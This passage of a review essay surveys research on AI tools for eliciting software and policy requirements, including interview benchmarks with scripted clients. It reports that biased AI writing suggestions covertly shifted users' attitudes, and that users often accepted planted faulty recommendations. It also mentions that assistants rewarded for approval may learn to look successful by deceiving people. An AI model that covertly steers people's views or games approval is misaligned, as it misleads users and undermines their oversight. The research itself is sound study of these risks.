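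A moderator then gave the requirements to GPT-4o, along with the person's age, education and experience, and told it to revise them as a product owner (the person who decides what a software team should build) would. For example, a student might write, "As a beginner, I want better error messages so that I can fix my code." The model might change "better error messages" to "error messages that name the faulty line and suggest a correction". A tester could check whether the software meets the new version, but the student might have wanted messages in simpler language.

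The participants compared each revision with their original on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". They rated its match to their intent, its readability, how clearly it gave the reason, and how well it avoided ambiguity. The typical rating was "better" on all four criteria, and no participant's median rating on any criterion was below "equal".

Mircea and colleagues report an effect size of about 0.88 for each quality, which is very large by the usual conventions. However, their test depends on the direction and ranking of people's ratings. When nobody favours the original, as happened here, the standard calculation gives a value close to 0.88 whether people rate the revisions "better" or "much better". The figure is therefore evidence that the participants agreed with one another. The typical rating, one step above "equal", is a better guide to how much the revisions improved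 on the originals.

The researchers also analysed all 130 ratings individually and found a smaller effect for matching the person's intent (0.76) than for the other three qualities (about 0.85). The model was best at improving the prose, although matching intent matters most in elicitation. In comments at the end, nine people mentioned lost meaning, lost focus or drift from the subject. One of them said a revision had missed the core of the requirement.

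Participants said that 43% of the revisions added something important that they had not mentioned, and that 35% helped them understand their own requirement. They found errors in only seven of the 130 revisions. The ten more experienced participants found errors in six of their revisions (12%), while the other 16 found errors in about 1% of theirs. Either the model made more mistakes with experienced people's requirements, or less experienced people missed the mistakes in theirs. Mircea and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. If they are right, a councillor's approval of an AI's rewording of a technical requirement gives little assurance that the rewording is correct.

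The study had no group that revised its own requirements without AI, and most people can improve a first draft if they look at it again. The participants also knew that an AI had written the revisions, which may have made some of them more generous and others more critical. Mircea and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hymel and Johnson in which a human expert and GPT-4 each turned fifty people's ideas for software projects into requirements. Those people thought GPT-4's requirements matched their intentions better than the expert's and were about as complete.

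### Discussion with and without AI

An organisation usually needs several people to agree on a requirements document. *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (Salgado Neto, Araujo and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared four ways of producing one. All four started from the same invented scenario, in which an organisation books its meeting rooms and laboratories by email and spreadsheet and often double-books them.

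Three software professionals discussed the problem and wrote the requirements document themselves. Another three held their discussion on Strateegia, an online platform that guides groups through debates and decisions, and the platform's built-in GPT tool wrote their document. The researchers produced two more documents with a language model, giving it only the scenario for one and the transcript of the first group's discussion for the other. Two requirements specialists then scored all four documents.

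| How the document was produced | Completeness | Clarity | Traceability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people discussed it and wrote it | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Three other people discussed it on Strateegia, and AI wrote it | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| AI wrote it from the scenario alone | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI wrote it from the first group's discussion | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

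The top and bottom rows give the most informative comparison, because both documents came from the same discussion. The people's own document scored 2.5 overall, and the model's scored 4.0. The group had evidently discussed more than it wrote down, so in this case the model helped by writing up what people had already said. The group on Strateegia also found its process clearer than the first group did (5.0 against 3.3), though it reported slightly more mental effort (3.3 against 3.0).

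Salgado Neto and colleagues conclude that AI works best when it has a human discussion to draw on, but their scores support this only weakly. The documents based on discussions differed by just 0.5 points in average overall quality from the one the model wrote without consulting anybody. With only two specialists scoring, one of them changing one mark by a single point would move an average by that much. There was also only one document of each kind, and the researchers rightly report no statistical tests.

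High ratings like the third document's may not show that a document captures what stakeholders want. The model that wrote it had spoken to no stakeholders, yet it scored a full point higher than three people who had discussed the problem. This was possible because the scenario was invented and the rooms had no real users, so the specialists could not check the document against anyone's needs. In a real organisation, the model would have to guess what people wanted, and an outside specialist might still rate a well-written guess highly.

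### When people adopt the suggestion

All these tools carry the risk that people will accept what the AI proposes instead of working out what they want. In the 43% of revisions that added an important point, some people may have forgotten to write the point down, while others may have found it important only once the model had suggested it. Participants may not have been able to tell the difference.

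*Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an AI's writing suggestions can change people's opinions. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, including the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Some had an AI assistant that offered to complete their sentences and consistently favoured one side. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own attitudes.

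The attitudes of people who had used the assistant moved towards its position by almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the published version in March 2026. An average shift of half a point is equivalent to half the people moving a full step, for instance from "neutral" to "agree". Scientific American notes that the same research group had already found in 2023 that short suggestions could sway opinions.

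About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, yet their views still shifted, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Most participants were unaware of the bias, and three-quarters of those who received biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", as Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports. Warning people beforehand or explaining the bias afterwards did not reduce the effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also gave some people the same points as ordinary text, which shifted their views less than live suggestions did.

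*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation from a study of people who wrote with an opinionated assistant. They began to evaluate and elaborate on the assistant's ideas instead of searching their memories for their own. If this explanation is right, timing should matter, because a suggestion that arrives before someone has formed a view may take the place of the view they would have formed. Mircea and colleagues had participants write their requirements before seeing any AI text, which should give some protection.

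The assistant in these experiments deliberately promoted one side, which a tool for gathering requirements normally wouldn't do. But any model that drafts a definition of "fairly" for a housing department has to list some criterion first. If it usually lists need first, many departments could end up with need-based rules that their officials believe they chose themselves.

### Asking questions can also lower people's guard

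*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem with tools that only ask questions and leave the answers to the person. In the experiment, 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half received a recommendation immediately. The assistant first asked the other half two questions about their preferences, then used their answers in its recommendation.

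Each person made three decisions, and in two of them the researchers had planted a recommendation that broke one of the stated requirements. In one task, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they would prefer to install it themselves, then recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone who checked the recommendation against them could find the mistake.

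| Result | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. Some of their extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations they received matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group's matched only by chance. This could explain why they accepted more of the correct answers, and perhaps some of the faulty ones.

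It is a weaker explanation for a difference within the group that answered questions. These people accepted the answer 60% of the time when the mistake was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% of the time when it was in a part that no question had covered. They named the mistake 23% and 37% of the time, respectively. People seem to have assumed that the assistant had dealt with installation because they had discussed it.

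A stakeholder's approval is therefore weaker evidence that a draft is right after an AI has interviewed her. An official who has just explained how she ranks need may sign off a draft that ranks need correctly but puts a family of six in a one-bedroom flat. The department could ask someone who wasn't involved in the interview to check the draft against its written rules. That would catch a rule the draft breaks, but not a goal the official had adopted from the model.

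### Which experiments could have detected a shift

To detect whether people have adopted views suggested by the AI, researchers need to compare the later judgements of people who had AI help with those of people who had none.

| Study | Relevant comparison | What it can show about adopted views |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Later judgements of people the model questioned and people who wrote alone | A large shift in one direction; they found none |
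| Shen and colleagues | None, since no stakeholder answered the model's questions | Nothing |
| Mircea and colleagues | Each person's original wording and the AI's revision | What the model added, but not whether the person already wanted it |
| Salgado Neto and colleagues | Documents from different groups | Nothing about individuals' views |
| Zheng and colleagues | Acceptance of mistakes with and without questions | Less careful checking, but not changed preferences |

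Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each test question in the groups the model had questioned and in the group that had written alone. They found no consistent difference, which is reassuring, but the check was limited. With about 25 people writing alone in each task, the share for a single question could be off by around 20 percentage points by chance. Comparing many questions would reveal a consistent push in one direction, but could miss a small push or one that moved different people in opposite directions. The model also asked about cases without arguing for an answer, so the result is little evidence about tools that propose wording.

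In a stricter test, researchers could show half of a group of housing officials a draft that defines fairness as greatest need, and the other half a draft that defines it as greatest gain. If each half approves the draft it saw, the goal came from the model. If most officials in both halves settle on the same definition, they probably already had a view and used the draft to express it. Researchers could test how firmly they hold that view by asking again a week later, after showing them the arguments for the other definition.

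A tool can change people's minds by helping them learn about their own values, which isn't a fault. The participant in the email task learned this way on seeing a .edu address. Similarly, an official who had never thought about applicants with disabled children might adopt a suggestion to give them priority, and still defend it a year later. The change is worrying if she would have accepted the opposite suggestion just as readily.

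### The people and outcomes missing from these studies

Most of these experiments measured how good a question, requirement or document seemed to whoever rated it. Li and colleagues came closest to measuring a result by comparing the model's predictions with people's own decisions, but those decisions came in the same session and had no consequences. None of the researchers built a system from the requirements and then checked whether it served people better. A trial could randomly assign projects to elicit requirements with or without AI, and later compare how often users complained, worked around the system or asked for changes. It would be slow and expensive, and the models would probably be out of date by the end, as GPT-4 and GPT-4o already are.

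The participants were mostly online workers, students and software professionals. Mircea and colleagues caution that patients, teachers or elderly people might get different results, because developers are used to abstract and structured descriptions. None of the studies set out to recruit government officials or senior executives, whose position is different. Someone describing which articles she likes is the only authority on the answer, whereas a minister speaks for a government whose members may disagree and whose aims she may prefer to keep vague.

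Because such people are hard to recruit, researchers have an incentive to simulate them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented people based on short descriptions. It imitated human answers well on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread. Questions about who should get help first are more like the ethical question than the other two.

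## Tests of AI interviewers on scripted stakeholders

In a scripted interview, a person or a language model plays a fictional client whose needs the researchers have already listed. The AI interviewer's score is the share of those needs it uncovers. If the script for a housing official contains ten needs and the interviewer finds six, it scores 60%, and the researchers can see which four it missed.

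Researchers can't get that figure from participants' ratings of a real interview. A script also lets them test every AI system on the same client as often as they like. But a scripted client doesn't have to live with the result, and the client's only needs are the ones the scriptwriter chose to include.

### A ski resort and a hair salon

Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, tested an interviewer built on GPT-4o with two prompts. The short prompt is three sentences long and tells the model to "bombard" the stakeholder with questions, asking one at a time, or two together if they are on the same topic. The long prompt adds a five-step interview guide and advice on handling errors. The researchers also trained the older GPT-3.5 on transcripts of interviews by students, but abandoned this version because its replies were incoherent and it once switched to another language.

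University students, most of them in computer science, played the client in 33 interviews. In 18, the client owned three ski resorts and wanted a system for bookings and management. In the other 15, the client ran a hair and nail salon and wanted software for appointments and staff schedules. The researchers derived 12 requirements for the ski resorts and 8 for the salon from the descriptions given to the students.

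In one ski interview, the model asked which staff would use the system and whether they needed different levels of access. The student said managers needed access to everything for their own resort, while other staff needed only their own department's data and the stock of the same department at the other resorts. The model then asked how often the resorts should synchronise their data, and the student said in real time. When it asked which existing software the system had to work with, the student said they would have to check with their team.

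With the short prompt, the model fully uncovered 61% of the requirements on average and partly uncovered another 13%. At that rate, it would fully uncover about seven requirements in a ski interview, partly uncover one or two, and miss about three. Korn and colleagues report no significant difference between the prompts, although two of the salon's requirements never came up in interviews with the long prompt.

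They judged this from the summary of each interview, which doesn't show who thought of a requirement. In one interview, the model asked the client how a customer would make a booking. The client wasn't sure and asked for help, so the model described the process instead. If its suggestion had matched an item on the list, it could have counted as a requirement the model had uncovered.

Each student also read another interview and rated how far it showed common mistakes, such as overlong questions. Korn and colleagues compared these ratings with those of 18 earlier interviews, which students had conducted after training to avoid such mistakes. The model made about as many mistakes as those students, and was better at setting priorities and summarising. The long prompt led to slightly fewer mistakes than the short one. But the paper doesn't report how many requirements the student interviewers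 uncovered, so the model's 61% can't be compared with a human score.

### ReqElicitGym

Students take time to recruit and don't all play a role the same way. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the client instead. Three doctoral students turned each of 101 website descriptions from an existing coding benchmark into a full specification, then wrote the short request that a client might begin with. Any detail in the specification that was missing from the request became an implicit requirement, something the client needs but won't mention unless asked. The 632 implicit requirements, about six per website, concern interaction (how people operate the site), content (what it shows) or style (how it looks).

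In the paper's example, a client says, "I want a website that allows me to search for stocks and generate reports". This leaves open how the search works, what the reports contain and what format they come in. Suppose the script specifies all three, plus a dark blue header. An interview under the test's rules could go as follows (the header, questions and answers are invented).

The interviewer begins by asking how people should search for stocks. A second language model, the judge, matches the question to a requirement on the list and passes that requirement to the client. The client answers that people should be able to search by company name or ticker symbol. The interviewer then asks whether users will need an account. Nothing on the list concerns accounts, so the client replies that it has no preference. Next, the interviewer asks what the reports should contain, and the client answers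 that they need price history and trading volume. The interviewer may ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, but it stops after these three. It has found two of the four requirements, so it scores 50%.

The test also scores timing. A requirement found at turn *i* earns

1 / log₂(*i* + 1)

which is 1 at the first turn, 0.63 at the second and 0.5 at the third. The interviewer earned 1.5, and three successful questions would have earned 2.13, so its timing score is 1.5 / 2.13 = 0.70. If it had stopped after its first question, it would have scored a perfect 1 for timing after finding only a quarter of the requirements. The share of requirements found is therefore the more useful measure.

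Jin and colleagues tested seven models, each with and without an instruction to reason before asking.

| Model | Requirements found | Found when reasoning first | Average turns without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 19% | 11.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 20% | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 20% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 11% | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 14% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 10% | 7.8 |
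| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 7% | 6.4 |

Some models stopped after four or five questions, although the client had more to tell them. GPT-5.2 used almost every turn but still found less than one requirement per website on average. No model found more than about 1% of the style requirements, whereas DeepSeek found nearly half of those on interaction and content. On average, the models did best on dashboards (27%) and worst on online shops (5%).

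Jin and colleagues checked the simulated client by replaying the questions from 33 interviews and comparing its answers with what the interviewees had said. Agreement on whether to reveal a requirement was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The interviewees were probably students playing a part, although Jin and colleagues call them real users, because the set contains 15 salon interviews and 18 ski interviews, the same numbers as in Korn and colleagues' study.

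### An interviewer with a structured checklist

In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model an experienced analyst's knowledge of what clients tend to leave out. Their system, OntoAgent, first builds a tree-shaped checklist from descriptions of other websites. The top level contains interaction, content and style. Interaction might have a branch for search, which holds details to settle, such as filters and sorting rules, each with a possible question.

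Before the interview, OntoAgent ranks the branches by how relevant they are to the client's request. At each turn, it takes these steps:

- It re-ranks the remaining details in the current branch in light of the conversation so far.
- It chooses the top one and writes a question that fits the conversation.
- It reads the answer and marks the detail as confirmed or rejected.
- It drops questions that the answer has made pointless. If the client doesn't want a login, for example, it drops every question about logins.

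After several fruitless questions about interaction, it asks whether the client has any other needs of that kind, and moves on if not.

The researchers tested OntoAgent on ReqElicitGym using GPT-5.1, and compared it with other ways of instructing the same model, including one based on Shen and colleagues' list of interviewers' mistakes.

| Instructions for GPT-5.1 | All requirements | Interaction | Content | Style |
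|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| LLMREI, long prompt | 38% | 56% | 50% | 5% |
| LLMREI, short prompt | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| List of mistakes | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

LLMREI's three-sentence prompt was enough to triple the model's score, so the seven models scored low partly because they received a basic prompt. Their scores also can't be compared with LLMREI's original 61%, because the students interviewed for that result could volunteer information and the simulated client couldn't.

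OntoAgent found a third more requirements than the list of mistakes did, but nearly all of its advantage came from style requirements. It did slightly worse on content requirements, although the paper claims that it beat every rival on every type. The researchers added its parts one by one. The checklist raised the score from 13% to 41%, ranking the branches beforehand raised it to 58%, re-ranking them during the interview raised it to 64%, and dropping pointless questions raised it to 69%. With six other underlying models, OntoAgent scored between 55% and 68%. Claude Opus 4.5 found 63% of the requirements with OntoAgent, compared with 8% with the basic prompt.

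OntoAgent built its checklist from the training part of the benchmark that also supplied the test websites, and the checklist's three top-level categories are the ones the test uses. The researchers excluded the test websites, so the system couldn't memorise the answers, but it could learn that such descriptions usually specify a visual style. An organisation might not be able to reproduce this advantage. A housing department would need a checklist based on similar projects elsewhere, and if none of those projects had covered appeals, the checklist would omit them too.

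### Newer models

By late 2026, developers had replaced all the models in these tests with stronger ones, and there appear to be no published ReqElicitGym results for the successors. The closest evidence comes from *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026), which tested GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B on recommending a book to a scripted user. The user might want, for example, science fiction for young adults published no later than 2001. When the user stated every requirement at the start, the models succeeded 98% of the time on average. When the user stated one requirement and revealed the others only if asked, the average fell to 76%, and most of these failures occurred because the models didn't ask. When instructed to ask first, every model succeeded at least 93% of the time.

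Models also tend not to ask follow-up questions in ordinary use. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked important information. The seven models it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of such cases. An organisation that wants an AI to interview its staff should therefore tell it to ask questions. The requirements in the book test concern only genre, language, country and date, and one broad question can reveal them all, so the test doesn't show how well the newer models would find less obvious needs.

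### Clients who hold back, disagree or haven't decided

Simulated clients are easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 customer-service tasks, and 31 language models played the same roles. The models were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start, and AI agents succeeded more often when serving them than when serving people. ReqElicitGym's client avoids one of these problems because it can't volunteer information, but it still answers every relevant question willingly. Binkhonain and Alharbi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education*, found a similar pattern with 69 students learning to interview. Those who questioned an automated stakeholder identified more of the system's features, but the students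 found human stakeholders more realistic.

Simulated clients can also be too easily satisfied. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user who wanted a logo and a banner. It responded about as positively to an agent that supplied only prompts for making them as to one that delivered the files. Counting the requirements an interviewer finds is therefore a safer test than asking the simulated client for its opinion.

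Officials may decline to answer a relevant question, and the book test simulates this. In its hardest condition, the user withholds at least one requirement and only accepts or rejects the books that the model proposes. The models succeeded 28% of the time on average, and they usually failed because they recommended a book without proposing it first. A simple program that used each rejection to rule out possible requirements solved 129 of the 135 tasks that had an answer. An interviewer could show drafts to a minister who won't state her aims and learn from her reactions. But she might reject a draft because a colleague is in the room, so her reactions may be less reliable evidence than those of the scripted user, who rejects a book only when it fails a requirement.

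None of these scripts contains a disagreement. The ski resorts have one owner, whose needs are compatible. If one housing official wanted flats to go to the neediest households and another wanted them to go where they would do the most good, an interviewer could score 100% by recording both needs, even though no system could satisfy both officials. A better test would script the two officials separately and give credit only if the interviewer reported the conflict.

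A script also assumes that the client already knows the answers. Narasimhan and Narasimhan cite a collection of 11,348 conversations in which people recommended films to each other. People stated 36% of their first requirements unprompted, 52% in answer to a question, and 12% only after a suggestion. Some of those people may not have known what they wanted until they heard the suggestion. In a real organisation, nobody has a complete list of needs to check an interviewer's results against. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) used a model to infer unstated needs from twelve interviews in a cybersecurity setting. Asking the stakeholders to confirm those needs could lead them to adopt the model's suggestions.

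ReqElicitGym treats a question about anything outside its list as wasted. But in a ministry, such a question may be the most useful one in the interview. Suppose an AI asks a housing official whether a family sleeping on a relative's floor counts as homeless, and she realises the department has never decided. Researchers could test for this by leaving some points in the script undecided and crediting an interviewer that records them as undecided instead of choosing an answer.

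## How people instruct AI agents and revise their instructions

A housing official who has never decided whether a family sleeping on a relative's floor counts as homeless can't put the answer in her instructions. An AI agent that only follows those instructions will have to decide for her. An instructable partner is an AI system that works with her to settle questions her instructions leave open. It takes a goal in ordinary language, keeps several interpretations open while they remain plausible, and asks which one she means when the answer would change what it does. It also shows her its current interpretation in words she can correct, and applies her correction to later cases.

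### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the official tells an agent to put the neediest households first. From her earlier messages, the agent estimates a 60% chance that she means those least likely to find a home on their own, and a 40% chance that she means those who have been homeless longest (the figures are invented). Acting on the more likely interpretation would succeed 60% of the time, while asking her would succeed every time, provided her answer settles the matter. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the gain of 40 percentage points outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

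In general, the gain from asking is 100% minus the chance that the most likely interpretation is correct, so if that chance is 95%, asking adds only 5 percentage points. An unreliable answer also reduces the gain. If the official sometimes misunderstands the question and answers correctly 90% of the time, the agent succeeds 90% of the time and asking adds 30 points. If she is right only 60% of the time, asking adds nothing, because the agent would do just as well by ignoring her answer.

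The benefit and burden of asking need a common unit, such as staff time. If a mistaken draft takes 20 minutes to correct, acting without asking wastes 8 minutes on average, which justifies a one-minute question but not a half-hour meeting. If the agent sends out offers of flats and a mistake takes 100 hours to sort out, even a 5% chance of a mistake wastes five hours on average, which justifies the meeting. If both interpretations put the same 200 households at the top, asking has no benefit, however uncertain the agent is.

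All of this assumes the agent has listed every goal the official might have. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that she means families with young children, which the agent hasn't considered. The real chances of the other two interpretations are then 48% and 32%, but the agent still uses 60% and 40%. If it acts without asking, it succeeds 48% of the time. If it asks her to choose between the two, it expects to succeed every time but succeeds 80% of the time, because she may pick the closer option when she means families. Further answers won't correct this by themselves, because the agent updates its estimates by multiplying the probability it already gives each goal, and a goal that starts at zero stays at zero. An open question such as "Who should come first?" could reveal the missing goal, but only if the agent can add it to the list.

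### Assistance games with an open list of goals

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share a reward, but only the person knows which goal earns it. The system has to infer the goal from what the person says and does, so it has a reason to ask questions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also argues for training assistants this way because an assistant rewarded for people's approval may learn to look successful, whereas one rewarded for achieving their real goal gains nothing by deceiving them. Before this paper, researchers had mostly used the method to solve toy problems, partly because it requires a model of how people will respond to the AI.

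Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a version of the assistance game in 2016 in which the person has one fixed goal from a known list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from his group at MIT, removes both restrictions. In its open-universe assistance games, the person has a set of goals in ordinary language that can grow, shrink or change during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals the system has satisfied. In the paper's example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12, and then says, in answer to a question, that it must contain no dairy.

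Counting goals this way gives them all equal weight. A basket with the wrong brand of flour scores the same as one that contains milk, even though milk could be dangerous for a shopper with an allergy. Ma and colleagues say the framework could also include constraints, but they study only goals in this work.

Nobody can solve such a game exactly, because there is no limit to the goals a person might express. Ma and colleagues approximate a solution with GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"). After each exchange, a language model proposes new lists of what the person may want, including things the person has only implied, and removes lists that no longer fit. The system always keeps one placeholder list, meaning "something else", which it can fall back on when no other list is likely.

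In one version of GOOD, a model then compares the lists two at a time and judges which better represents what the person wants. The winner gets two winning points and the loser two losing points. In a tie, each list gets one winning point if both seem likely, or one losing point if neither does. If *W* and *L* are a list's totals, its estimated win rate is

(*W* + 1) / (*W* + *L* + 2)

The agent treats a list as settled only if this rate is at least 85% and its statistical uncertainty is low. A list that wins its first three comparisons has a rate of 87.5% and passes. If it has lost one comparison, it needs eight wins to pass. The agent can talk to the person about lists that haven't passed, but it doesn't calculate the benefits or drawbacks of asking a question. A rate of 87.5% doesn't mean an 87.5% chance that the list is right, because a wrong list can win every comparison if its rivals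 are also wrong.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each, rewording every option four times to make 20 candidates per question. Comparing pairs of candidates identified the right option every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate or for probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, comparing pairs succeeded only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. The test used set questions rather than people's goals, but an agent that interviews an official faces the same difficulty in getting the right candidate onto the list.

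The researchers tested the whole system on buying groceries, operating a robot in a simulated home, and writing or repairing code. GPT-4o-mini played each user from a written profile, such as a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who likes lemon drizzle cake. It had instructions not to reveal its preferences immediately. The rival systems used the full conversation or a summary of it, without tracking goals. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat them on the final basket, actions or code, at a slightly higher cost per round. GOOD also scored far higher for interpretability, but the scoring rules penalised any system that didn't display its goals.

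Language models gave these scores. For a smaller set of runs, people recruited online also rated how well the results fitted the profiles.

| System | Groceries, people | Groceries, model | Robot, people | Robot, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no goal tracking | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD, comparing pairs of lists | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
| GOOD, picking the likeliest list | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |

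People also preferred GOOD, but in the robot task they gave the version that compares pairs less than half the advantage that the model judge did. Ma and colleagues defend using model judges by reporting correlations of 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot with human ratings, but each correlation is based on only the three systems in the table.

The simulated users' profiles also stayed the same throughout each conversation. The experiments therefore test whether GOOD can discover goals that a user already has. They provide little evidence about users who change their minds, although such users were a main reason for leaving the list open.

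### Instructions for a colleague and for an AI

People who don't expect an agent to ask questions may try to answer every question in advance. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers to choose a project that would take a new team member a few months. Each participant then spent 20 minutes writing a specification for a human colleague and 20 minutes on one for an AI system. Half the projects were software or design work, and the others included literature reviews and a home renovation.

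The specifications for AI averaged 346 words and those for colleagues 175. Both kinds usually covered the project's purpose, goals and milestones. For a colleague, participants tended to leave the method open and invite suggestions, which Petridis and colleagues compare to giving someone a compass. They gave AI more rigid instructions, or "railway tracks". All 16 participants specified in detail what the AI should produce, half told it which sources to use, and several told it when to stop and report. One participant's plan for a literature review required the AI to get her approval of the search criteria before looking for papers.

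In interviews, the participants explained these differences by what they assumed about each reader.

| | AI system | Human colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Follows the letter of an instruction but misses its purpose | Works out what the writer left unsaid |
| Drive | Keeps going until it has produced something | Works well if the project is motivating |
| Knowledge | Knows a great deal but may rely on the wrong sources | Has expertise that the employer checked when hiring |
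| Capacity | Can read almost anything at little cost | Has limited time and attention |

The last row has little to do with distrust. One participant would not give a person 5,000 files at once, because they would take up too much of that person's attention, but would happily give them to an AI. The difference in length therefore overstates how much more guidance participants thought an AI needed.

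Adding detail to instructions protects only against mistakes the writer can foresee. One participant worried that an AI told to use a database would pick a powerful one that was hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would choose something simpler. He could add a rule about databases, but the AI might make the same kind of mistake with another component. An official could write 40 rules for a housing agent and still not mention families sleeping on relatives' floors.

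The participants wanted an AI that would question the goal before starting, push back on flawed assumptions and remember the project. They did not want to have to motivate it or be polite to it. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI should show rough drafts, agree on when to check in, and do a small test run of the whole task first. For example, an AI agent that ranks housing applications might rank 20 past ones and explain each decision before it ranks 1,000 new ones. The official using it could then notice from those decisions that a rule was missing.

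The researchers did not test these suggestions. No AI carried out any of the specifications, so the study can't show whether the longer ones would have led to better work. It records what experienced users at one large technology company thought AI needed when GPT-5 was among the newest models. Petridis and colleagues expect people to need fewer step-by-step instructions as models improve, but think they will still have to communicate goals and agree on ways of working.

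### Corrections that become rules

An official shouldn't have to repeat a correction to an agent the next day. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns a user's corrections into reusable rules. The system helps the user organise a series of talks by email and proposes each step for approval. It stores policies in plain language, such as giving up on a speaker after three unanswered emails, along with email templates and "stop hooks", which make it pause and ask the user.

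In the paper's example, a speaker asks to present by Zoom. No policy covers this, so the system asks the organiser, who types "Zoom is allowed". The system records a rule and won't ask again if another speaker makes the same request. It also learns from edits, so when the organiser corrects the date format in one email, the next draft uses the new format.

It is harder to tell which later cases a correction should apply to. In the same email, the organiser adds that his adviser recommended the speaker. The date format belongs in every email, but the recommendation may be true of only one speaker. A housing official might let a family keep its place when it missed a deadline because a child was in hospital. A rule that forgave every missed deadline would go well beyond her decision. Asking her about the scope of a new rule is usually worth the effort, because an agent following a wrong rule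 will repeat the mistake in every later case.

Long and colleagues tested the system with ten people aged 21 to 30, all daily users of generative AI. On two consecutive days, each scheduled four simulated speakers for four dates. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting the system draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8. Their comfort with letting it send emails without approval rose from about 3 to 4.3, but it did not change significantly for emails asking a speaker for clarification. One participant explained that the policies rarely cover such emails. Reported effort fell from 3.2 to 1.9, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance.

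The study had no comparison group and measured how comfortable people felt, not whether their trust was justified. One participant reported skimming the rest of the screen because the system would flag anything unfamiliar. In a separate test with 100 messages, the system was right 93% of the time about whether a message needed the organiser's attention. The other 7% could include problems that someone skimming would miss. Planting mistakes in the system's proposals, as Zheng and colleagues did with an assistant's recommendations, would show whether people stop checking an agent that has learned their rules.

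Two PhD students also used DoubleAgents to organise three real events, with 27 invitations across them, and kept the right to approve every action. They had refined the rules in simulations beforehand, but real speakers still behaved unexpectedly, and one organiser went back to the simulation to adjust the rules. Long and colleagues have tried the system only on scheduling, with one organiser in charge of each event, so their results don't show how it would handle conflicting corrections from two officials.

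A system that learns from corrections also depends on people making them. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 people from different academic disciplines kept diaries of moments when a language model's response to a research task didn't fit what they wanted, noting what they had wanted, what the model produced and what they did about it. In three-hour workshops, they then identified the values at stake and designed ways to respond, using pictures and interface parts such as buttons and sliders.

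The participants mostly described unexpected responses, failed tasks and breaches of social expectations, not violations of an ethical principle. During the workshops, they connected these experiences to values such as research integrity and sustainability. The ways they designed to respond included adjusting the model's behaviour, working out why it had behaved that way, and deliberately stopping engagement with it. An agent that learns only from edits would learn nothing when a user stops engaging, and might even treat the silence as approval. The workshops produced ideas for interfaces but no working system, so they can't show whether people would use such controls or whether the controls would change a model's behaviour as intended.

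### Standards that change as people see results

Corrections are useful partly because people often discover what they want only when they see a result. Shankar and colleagues called one form of this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine professionals who had built language-model software to write checks for a simple task, in which GPT-3.5 picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen searched for automatic checks that matched their marks.

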